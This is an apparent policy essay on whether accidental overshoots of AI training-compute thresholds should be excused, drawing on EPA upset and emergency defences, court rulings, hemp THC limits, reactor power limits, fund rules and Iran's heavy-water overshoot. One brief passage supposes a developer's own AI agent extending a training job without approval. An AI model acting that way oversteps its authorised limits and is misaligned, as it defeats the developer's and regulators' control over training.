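The team that extended its run on day 60 fails the water test, for reasons that depend on what it knew. If it went ahead after somebody worked out that ten more days would take the total to 1.05×10^26 FLOP, the crossing was deliberate. It would then resemble a bypass, which the developer would have to justify with a reason such as preventing death or severe damage. The $34 million cost of two idle weeks would not qualify, because the bypass rule expressly excludes economic loss from delay. The comparison with the oil well does not help either, because a halted run can resume from its checkpoint, whereas oil lost from a damaged reservoir cannot be recovered.

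If nobody calculated that the extension would take the run past the threshold, the developer has a better argument that the noncompliance was unintentional, because it meant to train for ten more days but did not mean to pass the threshold. The defence would still fail, because the developer controlled the length of the run and forgetting to do the calculation is operational error. The duty to give advance notice would also have applied on day 60, since an extension is a planned change that may lead to a breach.

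A cluster that runs faster than planned is a slightly closer case. Nobody decided to use more compute, but in the earlier example the developer's own engineers had raised the speed, and the increase had been visible in the logs for weeks. A regulator would also ask why the job had no limit on total FLOP, since a plant without an ordinary safety device would struggle to show that its facilities were adequate.

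Most miscounts clearly fall within the exclusions. A developer makes an operator error if it leaves the compute used to generate attempts out of its reinforcement learning total, or if it switches to 8-bit arithmetic but keeps using the old peak speed in its calculations. A planned stage of reinforcement learning that takes a finished model over the threshold is not an incident at all.

Repeated overshoots would weaken even an otherwise good defence. In a case on a related rule, under which several breaches from one upset count as a single violation, the court held that violations that are long-standing, continuous or recur at the same time each year, as in warm summers, generally do not come from exceptional incidents (case summary, Environmental Law Reporter, 1999). A developer whose runs exceed their planned compute by a tenth each time has a planning problem and should raise its estimates.

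The requirement that the breach be temporary is hard to apply to compute. A plant's discharge falls back below its limit once the equipment works again, but a model's cumulative training compute never falls, so a model trained with 1.02×10^26 FLOP is over the threshold for as long as it exists. The developer could perhaps meet the requirement by returning to a checkpoint from before the crossing and sealing or deleting the later weights. A compute law that adopts the defence should therefore specify whether this counts as correcting the breach, because if it doesn't, no crossing could qualify.

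The evidence would be easier to supply. Developers already keep job logs and run configurations, which record the time of each change to the second. The rule calls for logs made at the time, so an analysis that the developer's lawyers commission after a regulator contacts it would be a poor substitute. To show proper operation, a developer would want a FLOP estimate for the approved plan, a running total that somebody checked, and an automatic stop below the threshold. To show that it took remedial steps, it would have to prove that it stopped training when it discovered it had crossed the threshold. Under the pollution rules, the expense of stopping would not excuse continuing.

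### A faulty meter and an intruder

Some accidents might pass the whole test. Suppose the developer rents its 50,000 chips and relies on the cloud provider's measurements to trigger an automatic stop at 9.8×10^25 FLOP. After a software update, the provider's meter reads 5% low. The team extends the run, trusting the stop to protect it, and the job ends during day 69 with a true total of about 1.03×10^26 FLOP.

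The fault was sudden and outside the developer's control, and the sensible safeguard the developer had installed failed because of it. A meter is monitoring equipment, so the event also fits the malfunction definition in section 63.2. If the provider admits the fault on day 90, the developer meets the water rule's deadline if it notifies the authority by day 91. The air rule's two working days would have expired long before, which is a strong reason to prefer a deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of the problem.

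A regulator would reply that the developer had a second way to measure compute, because its software also counted tokens and the token formula does not depend on the cloud company's instruments. The developer could reasonably answer that hardware and token estimates often differ by far more than 5%, so a new gap of that size would be easy to mistake for the usual disagreement. That answer is weaker if the two counts had tracked each other closely for weeks and then diverged on the day of the update.

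An error in another company's figures could work the same way. Suppose a developer builds on a model whose maker reported 6×10^25 FLOP of training compute, adds 3×10^25 of its own, and then learns that the true starting figure was 7.5×10^25. Its total is 1.05×10^26 FLOP instead of 9×10^25. The developer could not have checked the other company's logs, although it should have asked how the figure was calculated and how uncertain it was.

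Intruders are not a very promising excuse for crossing the threshold. Someone who breaks into a cluster to train a different model adds no compute to the developer's model, and slows its training by taking chips away. If the developer calculates its total from records for the whole cluster, the intruder's compute could make the developer's model seem to have crossed the threshold when it hasn't. Labelling each job with the model it trains would correct the total, so the developer wouldn't need a defence.

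An intruder causes a real crossing only by adding training to the developer's model, for example by restarting a finished job with a higher limit. Reaching the threshold from 9×10^25 FLOP would take 6.7 days on the entire cluster, or about 134 days on 5% of the chips. A developer that failed to notice either would have trouble proving that it operated its cluster carefully. From 9.9×10^25 FLOP, the entire cluster would need only about 16 hours, which an intruder could manage over a weekend. The intrusion defence is therefore most believable for developers that finished very close to the threshold, though a regulator might ask why they chose to finish so close.

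A developer's own AI agent might also extend a training job without approval. That looks less like an intrusion, because the developer installed the agent and gave it access to the cluster. A regulator would probably treat the extension as operator error or bad design, much as it would treat a new employee's mistake.

### Does a training run fail the way a furnace does?

All of this assumes that a training run is enough like a factory for the comparison to be useful. A serious objection is that a furnace can start to emit too much because a filter tears, without anyone deciding anything, whereas a training run continues only while its operator lets it, and software can end it at a chosen step.

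A broken filter raises a factory's emissions, but when chips or cables fail in a cluster, training stops and the model's compute total stops rising. An equipment failure can push a training run over a threshold only if it affects the equipment that counts compute or stops the job. A malfunction defence for training runs would therefore need to cover those failures and little else.

The reasoning of *Marathon Oil* also applies poorly to compute thresholds. The EPA set the limits in that case close to the best that good equipment could do, so some breaches were certain however hard a company tried. Legislators choose a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP with the danger in mind, not by measuring how precisely good developers can count. That makes it more like the limits that protect a river, which the upset defence does not cover.

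Unlike the oil companies, developers can also choose how much risk of a breach to accept. Suppose a developer's count has a standard error of 5%, with normally distributed errors. To be 99% sure of staying below 10^26, it should stop when its count reaches about 9×10^25. If it stops at 9.5×10^25, the chance that it has gone over is about one in seven. A developer that wants more certainty than the oil companies had can leave a wider margin. It would lose some training but would not have to close.

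A defender of the excuse could argue that the contrast with the furnace is overstated. A factory also runs only while its operator lets it, and the water rule expressly excludes the need to halt as a defence. The upset provision mostly excuses the time before the operator could reasonably have discovered the problem and brought it under control. A developer with a faulty meter is in the same position between crossing the threshold and discovering the crossing. On this view, the defence should cover only the FLOP added before the developer knew, or should have known, of the crossing.

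If refusing all excuses leads every careful developer to stop a tenth below the threshold, the law has in practice lowered the threshold by a tenth. Legislators may accept that, but they should recognise it as a drawback. It would most affect companies with the least accurate compute counts, which are likely to be the smaller ones.

### When the counting rule is in dispute

Developers have their best case for an excuse where the law is unclear about which compute counts toward the threshold. One example is the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can be enough to take a run over the threshold. A developer that left this compute out on a reasonable reading of the law, recorded its reasons and published its method has not been careless. If an authority later adopts the other reading, the model is over the threshold because of a decision the developer neither made nor could have predicted.

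Restarts after a crash raise the same problem but are closer to a real upset. The run described earlier twice had to go back to an old checkpoint. If an authority counted the compute used in the lost days, a technical fault would have pushed the run over the threshold, much as a torn filter pushes a factory over its emissions limit. The team chose to finish the run after the second failure, but it wanted only the model it had originally planned.

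Even so, the text of the upset defence would not fit either developer well. An authority's change of interpretation is beyond a company's control, but it is hardly an "exceptional incident" in the running of a plant, and the breach it creates is permanent. Such a developer would be better protected by a rule that covers anyone who followed a reasonable published method in good faith, or by one that applies new interpretations only to runs that start after the authority announces them.

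Water law avoids most of these disputes because the regulator prescribes how discharges are measured. Under section 122.41, a permit holder must test its discharges by approved procedures unless another rule requires a different method. If a limit depends on an average, the permit holder must use the arithmetic mean unless the permit specifies otherwise. The European Commission, by contrast, lets the provider choose the method.

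The type of average used can decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the token formula gives 8.5×10^25 FLOP for a run and the hardware formula gives 1.17×10^26, a typical gap. The geometric mean, which Erben and colleagues recommend, is about 9.97×10^25, just under the threshold. The arithmetic mean is 1.01×10^26, just over it. If a compute law punished crossings but didn't specify the formula and the average, developers would have a fair claim to an excuse. A legislature could remove most of that claim by specifying both before the run begins.

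## How the EPA withdrew the defences and what the courts decided

The EPA removed the emergency defence from its air-permit rules because it concluded that the Clean Air Act did not allow one, and restored it only after a federal court disagreed. The dispute was about who may excuse an accidental breach and how much the excuse may cover. Any law that forbids training past a compute threshold would have to specify both.

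The withdrawal did not include the upset defence in water law, which is in part 122 of the EPA's regulations. The 2023 rule amended only parts 70 and 71, which govern air permits, as the EPA explained when it rescinded the rule. The legal arguments also depended on particular words in the Clean Air Act.

### Rulings against exemptions and limits on fines

The Clean Air Act defines an emission limitation as a requirement that restricts emissions "on a continuous basis", but an EPA rule lifted the limits on hazardous air pollutants while a plant was starting up, shutting down or malfunctioning. A federal appeals court held the rule unlawful in *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2008). According to the D.C. Circuit's *SSM Litigation Group v. EPA* (2025), the 2008 court read the definition together with the EPA's duty to set standards for these pollutants and concluded that some standard must apply at all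 times.

Suppose a furnace may release 10 kilograms of dust an hour, and a torn filter lets out 60 kilograms an hour for five hours. Under an exemption for malfunctions, no limit applies during those hours, so there is no breach. Without the exemption, the extra 250 kilograms is a breach, and the remaining question is what penalty the operator should face.

*NRDC v. EPA* (2014) was about that later stage. The EPA had kept a limit in force but given operators a partial defence that protected them from fines if they could prove it. The Act lets judges impose "any appropriate civil penalties", and the court held that the EPA had unlawfully restricted that power. If a judge thought $50,000 was the right fine for the 250 kilograms, an EPA rule could not reduce it to zero.

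In May 2015 the EPA applied these rulings to the states. Each state has a plan for meeting national air-quality standards, which becomes federally enforceable once the EPA approves it. The EPA found that the plans of 36 states contained unlawful provisions on startups, shutdowns and malfunctions, and ordered the states to revise them. Baker Botts' *EPA’s New SSM Memo* (2026) lists four kinds:

- automatic exemptions from a limit;
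- "director's discretion" clauses, which let a state official grant exemptions case by case;
- clauses that could stop anyone but the state from enforcing a limit;
- affirmative defences, whether they removed all liability or only some remedies.

In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA withdrew the order for Texas, North Carolina and Iowa, and issued guidance that exemptions and affirmative defences might sometimes be acceptable. It returned to the 2015 policy in September 2021, under President Biden, according to EPA's *Emissions During Periods of Startup, Shutdown, & Malfunction (SSM)*.

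The emergency defence for air permits had a similar history. The EPA created it in 1992 for state-issued permits and extended it in 1996 to permits the agency issues itself. The EPA proposed removing the defence in 2016, but the first Trump administration dropped the proposal, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms the Affirmative Defense for Emergency Events*. The Biden administration revived the proposal, and the final rule of July 2023 removed the defence and required states to delete it from their permit programmes and existing permits.

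### The March 2024 ruling on state plans

The lawsuit over the 2015 order took almost nine years, partly because the D.C. Circuit put it on hold while the first Trump administration reviewed the policy. In March 2024 the court vacated much of the order in *Environmental Committee of the Florida Electric Power Coordinating Group v. EPA*.

A state's plan can contain "emission limitations", which must be continuous, and other "control measures", which need not be. The Act requires whichever of these are "necessary or appropriate" to meet its goals. The EPA had treated every provision it objected to as an emission limitation without first finding that it had to be one, so the court threw out the order as it applied to automatic exemptions, director's discretion clauses and complete defences to liability.

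Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Largely Vacates EPA State Implementation Plan Call* interprets the decision to mean that a standard with a built-in exemption is a permissible control measure. Under Baker Botts's narrower reading, the EPA can object to an exemption again if it first makes the missing finding. The narrower reading fits the EPA's later guidance, under which the agency still decides plan by plan whether an exemption is permissible.

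The judges upheld the order as it applied to two kinds of clause. The first is a defence that removes only particular remedies, such as fines, and leaves a court free to order the plant to comply. The second limits enforcement by others, which a state can't do, although it may itself decide not to sue. Sidley notes, for example, that Tennessee's provision on its own enforcement discretion was ambiguous enough to be read as blocking lawsuits by the federal government and by citizens.

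### *SSM Litigation Group v. EPA*

A coalition of trade associations whose members hold air permits brought the 2025 case. (SSM stands for startup, shutdown and malfunction.) The EPA first argued that the coalition had not shown it represented any company harmed by the 2023 rule. The D.C. Circuit accepted sworn statements from groups such as the American Chemistry Council, even though the coalition had filed them late, and then considered the EPA's two reasons for removing the defence.

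The EPA's main argument for withdrawal was that the defence took the decision about penalties away from judges, as the rule in *NRDC* had done. By the time of the hearing, it had conceded that the March 2024 ruling defeated this argument. The judges in that case had distinguished a complete defence from one that only blocks certain remedies after a court has found a violation. A complete defence concerns liability, which a court must settle before it considers penalties. If the operator proves an emergency, there is no violation to punish, so the defence does not limit the judge's power to choose an appropriate fine.

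Oddly, this means the EPA may give an operator a complete defence, which blocks both fines and court orders, but not a narrower one that blocks only fines. This is because the EPA writes the emission rules and can therefore decide which breaches make an operator liable. Once an operator is liable, the Act gives the choice of remedy to the court.

The EPA also argued that the defence worked as an exemption, so the limit was no longer continuous. This argument had some support, because the 2024 opinion had described complete defences as "functionally exemptions". The judges replied that the earlier court had used the phrase only to distinguish complete defences from partial ones, and had not decided whether a complete defence makes a limit non-continuous. They now decided that it does not. An exemption lifts the limit in advance, whereas a defendant needs an affirmative defence only after exceeding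 a limit that applied.

A successful defence and an exemption may seem much the same to people downwind of the furnace, because they breathe the same 250 kilograms and the operator pays nothing in either case. The difference matters more to the operator, who cannot know while the filter is torn whether a judge will accept the defence. The defence fails if the operator cannot show proper operation, prompt notice and reasonable efforts to limit the emissions, so the operator has a reason to act as though the limit still applies. Drafters could attach the same conditions to an exemption, but they would have to remember to do so.

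The court reversed the 2023 rule because both of the EPA's legal reasons were wrong and the agency had offered no separate policy reason. It did not hold that air permits must contain the defence, so a future EPA could try again to withdraw it on policy grounds. In *Marathon Oil*, by contrast, the judges had ordered the agency to write an excuse into the permits.

### What the EPA and the states have done since

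Environmental groups asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision conflicted with earlier rulings of the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court. The court refused on 2 January 2026. The EPA restored the old text on 1 June without inviting public comment, saying it had no choice.

States no longer have to delete the defence, but the June rule does not require states that already deleted it to restore it. Two identical plants in different states may therefore have different defences for the same accident. Beveridge & Diamond advised companies to press their states to restore the defence.

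On 12 June the EPA also withdrew part of its earlier findings that 13 air agencies had failed to revise their plans. The withdrawal lifts the deadlines for imposing sanctions or a federal plan on six of them, in Alabama, Ohio, Rhode Island, South Dakota, West Virginia and the District of Columbia (EPA, 2026). Four state agencies still have revisions to make, according to Harvard EELP's regulatory tracker, *Power Plant Startup, Shutdown, and Malfunction Rule* (2026).

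A memorandum of 1 September sets out how the EPA will judge future plans. If a state relies on a provision to meet an air-quality standard, for example by assuming in its calculations that a pollution control always runs, the EPA will usually presume that the provision must be continuous, though the state can argue otherwise. The memorandum is not binding, and Baker Botts noted in October that the agency had not systematically reviewed existing plans against the two rulings. It adds that the EPA expects the 2025 reasoning to cover complete defences in state plans as well as those in permits.

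The memorandum also allows a state to set a different limit for startups and shutdowns, as long as some restriction always applies. The furnace might have a limit of 10 kilograms an hour in normal operation and 30 while it heats up. This avoids the problem in *Sierra Club* without requiring a plant to meet its normal limit when its equipment can't.

Some disputes remain open. The EPA has said it will reconsider its December 2024 rejection of a Texas plan for emissions during startup, shutdown and planned maintenance at eight coal-fired power plants, as E&E News' *EPA will reconsider Texas power plant plan denied under Biden* reports. In June 2024 it proposed removing affirmative defences from its rules for 18 industrial sectors, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Reinstates Title v Emergency Affirmative Defense*, but the 2025 ruling may allow it to keep some of those defences.

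### Four ways to excuse an accident

These cases distinguish four legal devices. An exemption temporarily lifts the limit. A complete defence leaves the limit in force but removes all liability from a defendant who proves the required facts. A penalty limit leaves the defendant liable but protects it from fines. Prosecutorial discretion lets an authority choose not to bring a case, but changes neither the limit nor the liability.

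Suppose a law forbids training past 10^26 FLOP without a licence. It applies to the developer whose cloud provider's faulty meter let its run reach about 1.03×10^26 FLOP, and the regulator wants both a fine and an order to seal the weights.

| Device | Did the developer breach the limit? | Can a judge fine it? | Can a judge order it to seal the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption during meter faults | No | No | No |
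| Complete defence, if the developer proves it | Yes, but it is not liable | No | No |
| Penalty limit, if the developer proves the facts | Yes, and it is liable | No | Yes |
| Regulator decides not to sue | Yes | Only if somebody else sues | Only if somebody else sues |

The last column matters more for compute than for air pollution. By the time a judge hears the furnace case, the operator has replaced the filter and the dust is no longer in the air, so an order to stop would achieve little. In the compute case, the developer still has the model trained with 1.03×10^26 FLOP and may want to use it, release it or train it further. A complete defence would excuse the developer for the accident and could also prevent a court from doing anything about the model.

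Prosecutorial discretion is the simplest device because it needs no extra text in the statute, but it gives the developer the least security. As the judges in *Marathon Oil* objected, the regulator may change its mind and other people may sue anyway.

### Should an unavoidable breach go unpunished?

One argument for withdrawing the defences is that pollution from a breakdown does the same damage to the lungs of people living nearby whether or not the operator was at fault. Industrial sources emit more pollution when they start up, shut down or break down than in normal operation, and the EPA warned in 2015 that this could harm the health of neighbouring and downwind communities. When it returned to that policy in 2021, the agency added that limits should be enforceable everywhere, including in minority, low-income and indigenous communities that already bear too much pollution.

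The other argument concerns incentives. Suppose a second, independent system for counting FLOP costs $400,000 per run and reduces the chance of an accidental crossing from 2% to 0.5%. If every crossing brought a $50 million fine, the reduction would be worth $750,000, so the developer would buy the system. A developer that expected to win a complete defence every time would save nothing by buying it. A judge could decide that a careful developer would have had a second system, but only if somebody told the judge that it existed and what it cost.

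A limit on penalties weakens this incentive less. If a judge could still seal a model that took $160 million of chip time, the same reduction in the risk of a crossing would be worth up to $2.4 million to the developer, even if it never paid a fine.

The opposing argument is that it is unfair to punish a company for something it could not have prevented. Beveridge & Diamond, which advises companies on air rules, complains that without an exemption or a defence, regulators often act as though industry must achieve "100% compliance 100% of the time". When the EPA announced the restored rule in May 2026, it promised that facilities that act in good faith "will not be unjustly punished". A company also learns little from a fine for an unavoidable accident, because no cheaper precaution was available.

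Defenders of the 2023 rule can reply that the Act already deals with unfairness, because a judge who must choose an "appropriate" penalty can choose a very small one for a blameless operator. That is a good answer on fines, but the operator would still have paid lawyers and have a violation on its record, and it might also face a court order.

Neither side's case is as strong for compute as for emissions, since a small overshoot doesn't harm people nearby as excess pollution can, and few crossings are unavoidable. The incentive argument carries over best, because punishing a crossing would mainly serve to make developers count compute carefully and leave a margin, and a generous excuse would undermine that.

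### What an AI statute should settle in its text

A licensing statute should state that its threshold applies at all times, including while a meter is faulty, and that every FLOP counts towards the total, whatever caused it. An exemption for accidents would have strange effects because a model's total never falls. If the exemption ended when the cloud provider admitted the fault on day 90, the developer would begin day 91 with a model already over the threshold. Under a law against further training, it would need a licence to continue, and if the law also restricted holding such a model, it would be in breach without having done anything new.

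Legislators who want some flexibility could borrow the EPA's idea of an alternative limit. A law might set the usual threshold at 10^26 FLOP and a limit of 1.05×10^26 for a developer that can document a meter fault. The higher limit would cover the developer in the example but not a run that reached 1.2×10^26. But some developers would be tempted to treat the higher limit as the real one.

The statute should also name who may excuse a crossing, whether a court, the licensing agency or both, and specify whether one authority's decision binds the others. Otherwise, a developer could get a letter of forgiveness from the federal agency and still be sued by a state or a private plaintiff. Legislators would also do better to write the conditions themselves than to leave them to an agency, because agency policy can change during a run. The EPA reversed its policy on accidents in 2020 and again in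 2021, and a developer planning a run of several months needs to know which rule will apply when the run ends.

Most importantly, the excuse for compute overruns should block a fine but not an order to stop. A developer whose meter failed through no fault of its own does not deserve a penalty, but an authority may still have good reason to make it stop training, or to seal the weights while somebody tests the model.

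The courts refused to let the EPA create that kind of excuse because Congress had already given judges the choice of remedy, and an agency could not take part of it back. A legislature writing a new statute does not face that limit. It can provide that a court may not fine a developer that proves the crossing was beyond its control, but may still order it to halt. If the statute instead gave courts a general power over penalties and left accidents to an agency, the agency might lawfully be able to offer only a complete defence, which would also excuse the developer from halting.

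The EU AI Act already works partly this way, because its fines depend on fault but its extra duties for systemic-risk models apply regardless of fault. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that missed a deadline because of somebody else's faulty meter would have to rely on the enforcer's leniency.

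## How other regimes treat small accidental overshoots

Some regulators separate the duty to correct an accidental breach from the punishment for it. Hemp farms, nuclear reactors, investment funds and Iran's nuclear programme have all faced limits on quantities that can drift upwards. In each case, rule-makers had to decide how much drift to tolerate, what to do about the excess, and when to treat an accident as a fault.

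### A hemp crop above the THC limit

Hemp and marijuana are the same species, and US federal law distinguishes them by their concentration of THC, the compound that produces a high. Hemp may contain no more than 0.3% THC by dry weight. Farmers can choose the seed and the harvest date but can't set the concentration directly, so they often exceed the limit by accident. State and tribal reports in 2020 covered 6,166 acres planted under new hemp plans, and about 730 of them (12%) were subject to disposal, according to the Federal Register (2021).

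The Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Hemp Production Program* (2021) allows growers some error in the test. The laboratory must report its measurement uncertainty with its result, and the crop passes if the resulting range includes 0.3%. A result of 0.35% with an uncertainty of 0.06 points either way gives a range of 0.29% to 0.41%, so the farmer may sell the crop. The advocacy group Vote Hemp noted in a comment on the rules that the Agriculture Department wanted "a high degree of certainty" that a crop was over the limit before requiring disposal. The group objected that the allowance left out the error from choosing which plants to test.

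If the crop fails, the grower must correct the problem, however careful they were. They can destroy the plants, for example by burning them or ploughing them into the soil. Or they can remediate the crop, either by destroying the flowers and keeping the rest or by shredding whole plants into a uniform mass, and have it tested again.

The rules treat the grower's fault separately. A grower who made reasonable efforts does not commit a negligent violation if the crop is at or below 1.0%, which is more than three times the limit. An older wording, which FindLaw reproduces, set this threshold at 0.5%. A negligent grower must follow a corrective plan for at least two years but faces no criminal enforcement. A grower who commits a third negligent violation within five years loses their licence for the next five. If the grower acted recklessly or on purpose, the department must report them to the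 Attorney General.

Congress narrowed the definition of hemp in November 2025, mainly to remove intoxicating products from shops. According to Legal Reader's *Federal Hemp Rules Restricting THC Face Pushback*, the 0.3% limit will apply to total THC, including an acid that can turn into THC when heated, and a finished product may contain at most 0.4 milligrams per container. Most of the changes are due on 11 December 2026, after a one-month delay described in Mondaq's *A Temporary Reprieve For Hemp-THC Products… But What Now?* (2026). CBS News' *Federal hemp THC ban looms as Congress returns* reports a late effort in the Senate to reverse the changes. The field test should change little because it already counts total THC.

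### Reactor power and fund holdings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a maximum heat output for each reactor core, which the operator needs permission to raise (*Fact Sheet on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*, 2008). This limit differs from the safety limits described earlier, which force a shutdown. Heat output fluctuates even at steady full power, so an operator aiming for exactly the licensed figure will sometimes slightly exceed it. The NRC requires the operator to bring the power back down after a brief drift over the limit, but it faults an operator who deliberately runs above the limit, even by a small amount.

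Fluctuations in a reactor's power are easier to recognise than to define. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a 1980 memo to judge compliance with licensed power limits until August 2007, when a notice called RIS 2007-21 replaced it. By November, operators were uncertain what counted as complying, according to *Licensed Power Limit* (2007), the NRC's slides for a meeting on the subject. The slides propose restoring parts of the memo and defining "steady state". One possible definition would use average power. Under that definition, a reactor licensed for 2,609 megawatts could run at 2,620 for one hour and 2,598 for the next, because it would average exactly its limit.

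The NRC also allows for measurement error when it sets a reactor's licensed power limit, and it allows less for operators that measure power more accurately. In December 2007 it raised the limit at Crystal River 3, a Florida reactor, by 1.6% to 2,609 megawatts because the plant would use more accurate equipment (NRC's *Crystal River Unit 3* (2007)). Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, received a similar increase in January 2004, from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts, but the operator then learned that its new flowmeter might be inaccurate. It asked for the old limit back, and the NRC restored it a week later, before the plant had used the extra power, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

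A European investment fund can exceed a legal limit on its holdings without making a trade. Under the UCITS Directive, the EU law on funds sold to the general public, a fund may usually put no more than 5% of its assets into one issuer's securities, though national law may raise this to 10% under certain conditions. Suppose a €100 million fund subject to the 10% limit holds €9 million of one company's shares. If those shares rise by 20% and the fund's other assets don't change in value, the holding is worth €10.8 million out of €101.8 million, or 10.6%.

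Under Article 57 of the directive, a fund that exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control must make correcting the excess its priority when selling assets, while taking due account of its investors' interests. The manager here would have to sell about €620,000 of the shares, but could take some time to avoid a bad price. A manager who went over the limit by buying more shares could not rely on Article 57, because the purchase was within the fund's control.

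### Was Iran's extra heavy water a violation?

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors that use it can produce plutonium for weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran had to make any heavy water beyond its needs available for export. The text, as quoted by SBS, reads "Iran's needs are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes".

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured 130.9 tonnes on 17 February 2016, about 0.7% over the figure. According to the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the inspectors had sealed 20 tonnes for export a few days earlier, and the shipment had left Iran by 24 February.

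The stock reached 130.0 tonnes again on 25 October. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, raised his concern with Iran on 2 November. The IAEA reported that month that its inspectors had measured 130.1 tonnes on 8 November. Iran offered to send away 5 tonnes, then raised the amount to 11, which left the country on 19 November. The IAEA verified the shipment at its destination on 6 December, four weeks after it measured the excess.

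Iran denied that it had broken any limit. "Who is the native English speaker to tell me what estimated means?" asked its envoy, Reza Najafi (Ynetnews' *US, Iran clash over heavy water limits*). He also said that exceeding the estimate by 1–2% was technically allowable, according to the Financial Tribune. A 2% margin would be 2.6 tonnes, enough to cover both overshoots. Iran also argued that it could keep the excess if it had no buyers.

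American officials described the overshoot differently. Laura Holgate, the US envoy to the IAEA, insisted that Iran would not be in compliance until it delivered the excess to a foreign buyer. But Mark Toner, a State Department spokesman, declined to use "the V word". He said that 130 tonnes was "not a hard, certain figure", though it was a ceiling (The Algemeiner's *US State Department Declines to Acknowledge Apparent Iranian Violation of Nuclear Deal* (2016)).

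Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report*, did call the second overshoot a violation. They pointed out that Iran kept producing heavy water for two weeks after reaching the cap. It could have diluted the excess in a river, since heavy water is not radioactive. Their figures suggest that Iran did slow down, though. The stock had been growing by almost 0.9 tonnes a fortnight since the end of August, but grew by only about 0.1 tonnes in those two weeks.

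Blanc and Acton (2017), in *The Trump Administration and the Iran Nuclear Deal*, thought that Iran was keeping to the deal as a whole, but they too concluded that it had twice broken a clear limit, and they called its reading of the text "specious". They judged the immediate danger very small because Iran had no reactor that could use the heavy water to make useful quantities of plutonium. Theirs seems the best account of the episode, since the other parties had rejected Iran's reading in February and Iran could hardly have been surprised by the limit in November.

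The deal's enforcement mechanism may help explain why the State Department avoided the word. Any participant could take an unresolved dispute to the UN Security Council, where a single permanent member could bring back all the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. That would have been an extreme response to 100 kilograms of heavy water, and officials with no smaller penalty available have a reason to deny that a breach occurred. Nikki Haley, then the US ambassador to the UN, later criticised the Obama administration for refusing to declare a violation. If the only penalty in a compute law were very large, a regulator might also decline to call small crossings violations.

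The size of an overshoot is also weak evidence of intent. Iran slightly exceeded the limit again in November 2019, but not by accident, since it had announced in May that it would no longer keep to the limit, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) recounts.

### Correction whatever the fault

In all four cases, anyone over the limit must correct the excess, however careful they were. Whether they are punished depends on how large the excess is, how careful they were beforehand, and how they respond.

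| Case | Limit | Tolerance | Correction | Where fault begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hemp | 0.3% THC | The laboratory's reported uncertainty | Destroy the crop, or remediate and retest | No reasonable efforts, or a crop above 1.0% |
| US reactors | Licensed heat output | Brief fluctuations | Bring the power back down | Deliberate operation above the limit |
| European funds | 5% or 10% of assets in one issuer | Excesses beyond the fund's control | Give priority to removing the excess | An excess the fund could control |
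| Iran's heavy water | 130 tonnes | None agreed, though Iran claimed 1–2% | Ship the excess abroad | Never defined |

The hemp rules are the strongest precedent because they set out every step in advance and are routinely applied to accidents. The Iranian heavy water case is the weakest because the governments involved improvised their response and had diplomatic reasons to be lenient.

The pattern is easy to apply to a compute law that only requires reporting. A developer that crossed the threshold by accident would send the notice late and carry out any required assessments, and any fine would depend on its conduct. The pattern is harder to apply to a law that forbids training past 10^26 FLOP without a licence, because late paperwork can't bring the developer back into compliance.

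### How wide should a tolerance band be?

The hemp test resolves measurement uncertainty in the grower's favor. If a compute law did the same with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer that could count its compute to within 5% would pass with a reported total of up to 1.05×10^26, because the low end of its range would still be at the threshold. A developer that could count only to within 30% would pass with up to 1.43×10^26, so the least accurate developers could overshoot the most. Growers can't gain from inaccurate measurement in this way, because trained agents take the samples and registered laboratories test them, whereas a compute regulator would depend on the developer's own logs.

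The reactor approach makes the operator stay far enough below the limit to allow for measurement error. A developer with a 5% error would have to stop at about 9.5×10^25 FLOP, and one with a 30% error at about 7.7×10^25. A developer that cut its error from 30% to 5% would gain 1.8×10^25 FLOP, or about 12 days of training on the 50,000-chip cluster. This approach suits compute better because it rewards accurate counting. The regulator could also withdraw the extra room if a meter proved unreliable, as happened at Fort Calhoun. Averaging over time might suit a reactor, but it would not work for cumulative compute, which never falls.

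A rule could set a separate band above the threshold within which an overshoot is not treated as the developer's fault. Copying the hemp ratio would put the top of that band at 3.3×10^26 FLOP. The 50,000-chip cluster would need five more months of training to get there from 10^26, which no developer would do by accident. The hemp band is wide because crops vary, whereas the extended run and the faulty meter described earlier produced overshoots of 5% and 3%. A 10% band would cover both and would let the cluster train for just under a week past the threshold.

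As with the alternative limit suggested earlier, developers might treat the top of the band as the real threshold. Hemp growers have little reason to aim for 0.9% THC. A careful grower at that level is not punished as negligent, but still has to destroy or remediate the crop. A 10% band for compute would work in the same way only if the developer had to give up the excess. If it could keep and use a model trained with 1.09×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would in practice be 1.1×10^26.

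Any allowance for overshoots also has to be a number. Another part of Iran's nuclear commitments allowed it to operate "roughly 10" advanced IR-6 centrifuges, and it reportedly ran as many as 13. Some of the other parties thought "roughly" allowed 11, while others thought 13 might be acceptable. Blanc and Acton report that the United States and its European partners settled on 11, a limit Iran observed without formally accepting. A compute law that allowed "minor" or "insubstantial" overshoots would invite the same argument.

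### Giving up the excess compute

Destroying the crop, turning down the reactor, selling the shares or exporting the water removes the excess. Halting a training run leaves the weights in place, so a correction has to involve either going back to an earlier checkpoint or sealing the later ones.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is much like remediating a hemp crop, because the developer discards the part that is over the limit and keeps the rest. The developer that extended its run to day 70 could return to its day-66 checkpoint, just below the threshold, and have someone confirm the total compute. That would waste four days of training, or about $9.6 million of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. The remaining model would be almost as capable, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 already accepts models trained with that much compute. Losing the extra training ensures that the developer gains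 nothing from going over, which is the purpose of the correction.

Sealing the weights is closer to what happened to Iran's heavy water, much of which went into storage in Oman until a buyer could take it. Albright and Stricker objected that the water there was still technically under Iranian control and that the IAEA did not monitor it. Sealed weights have the same weakness unless an outside body holds part of the key.

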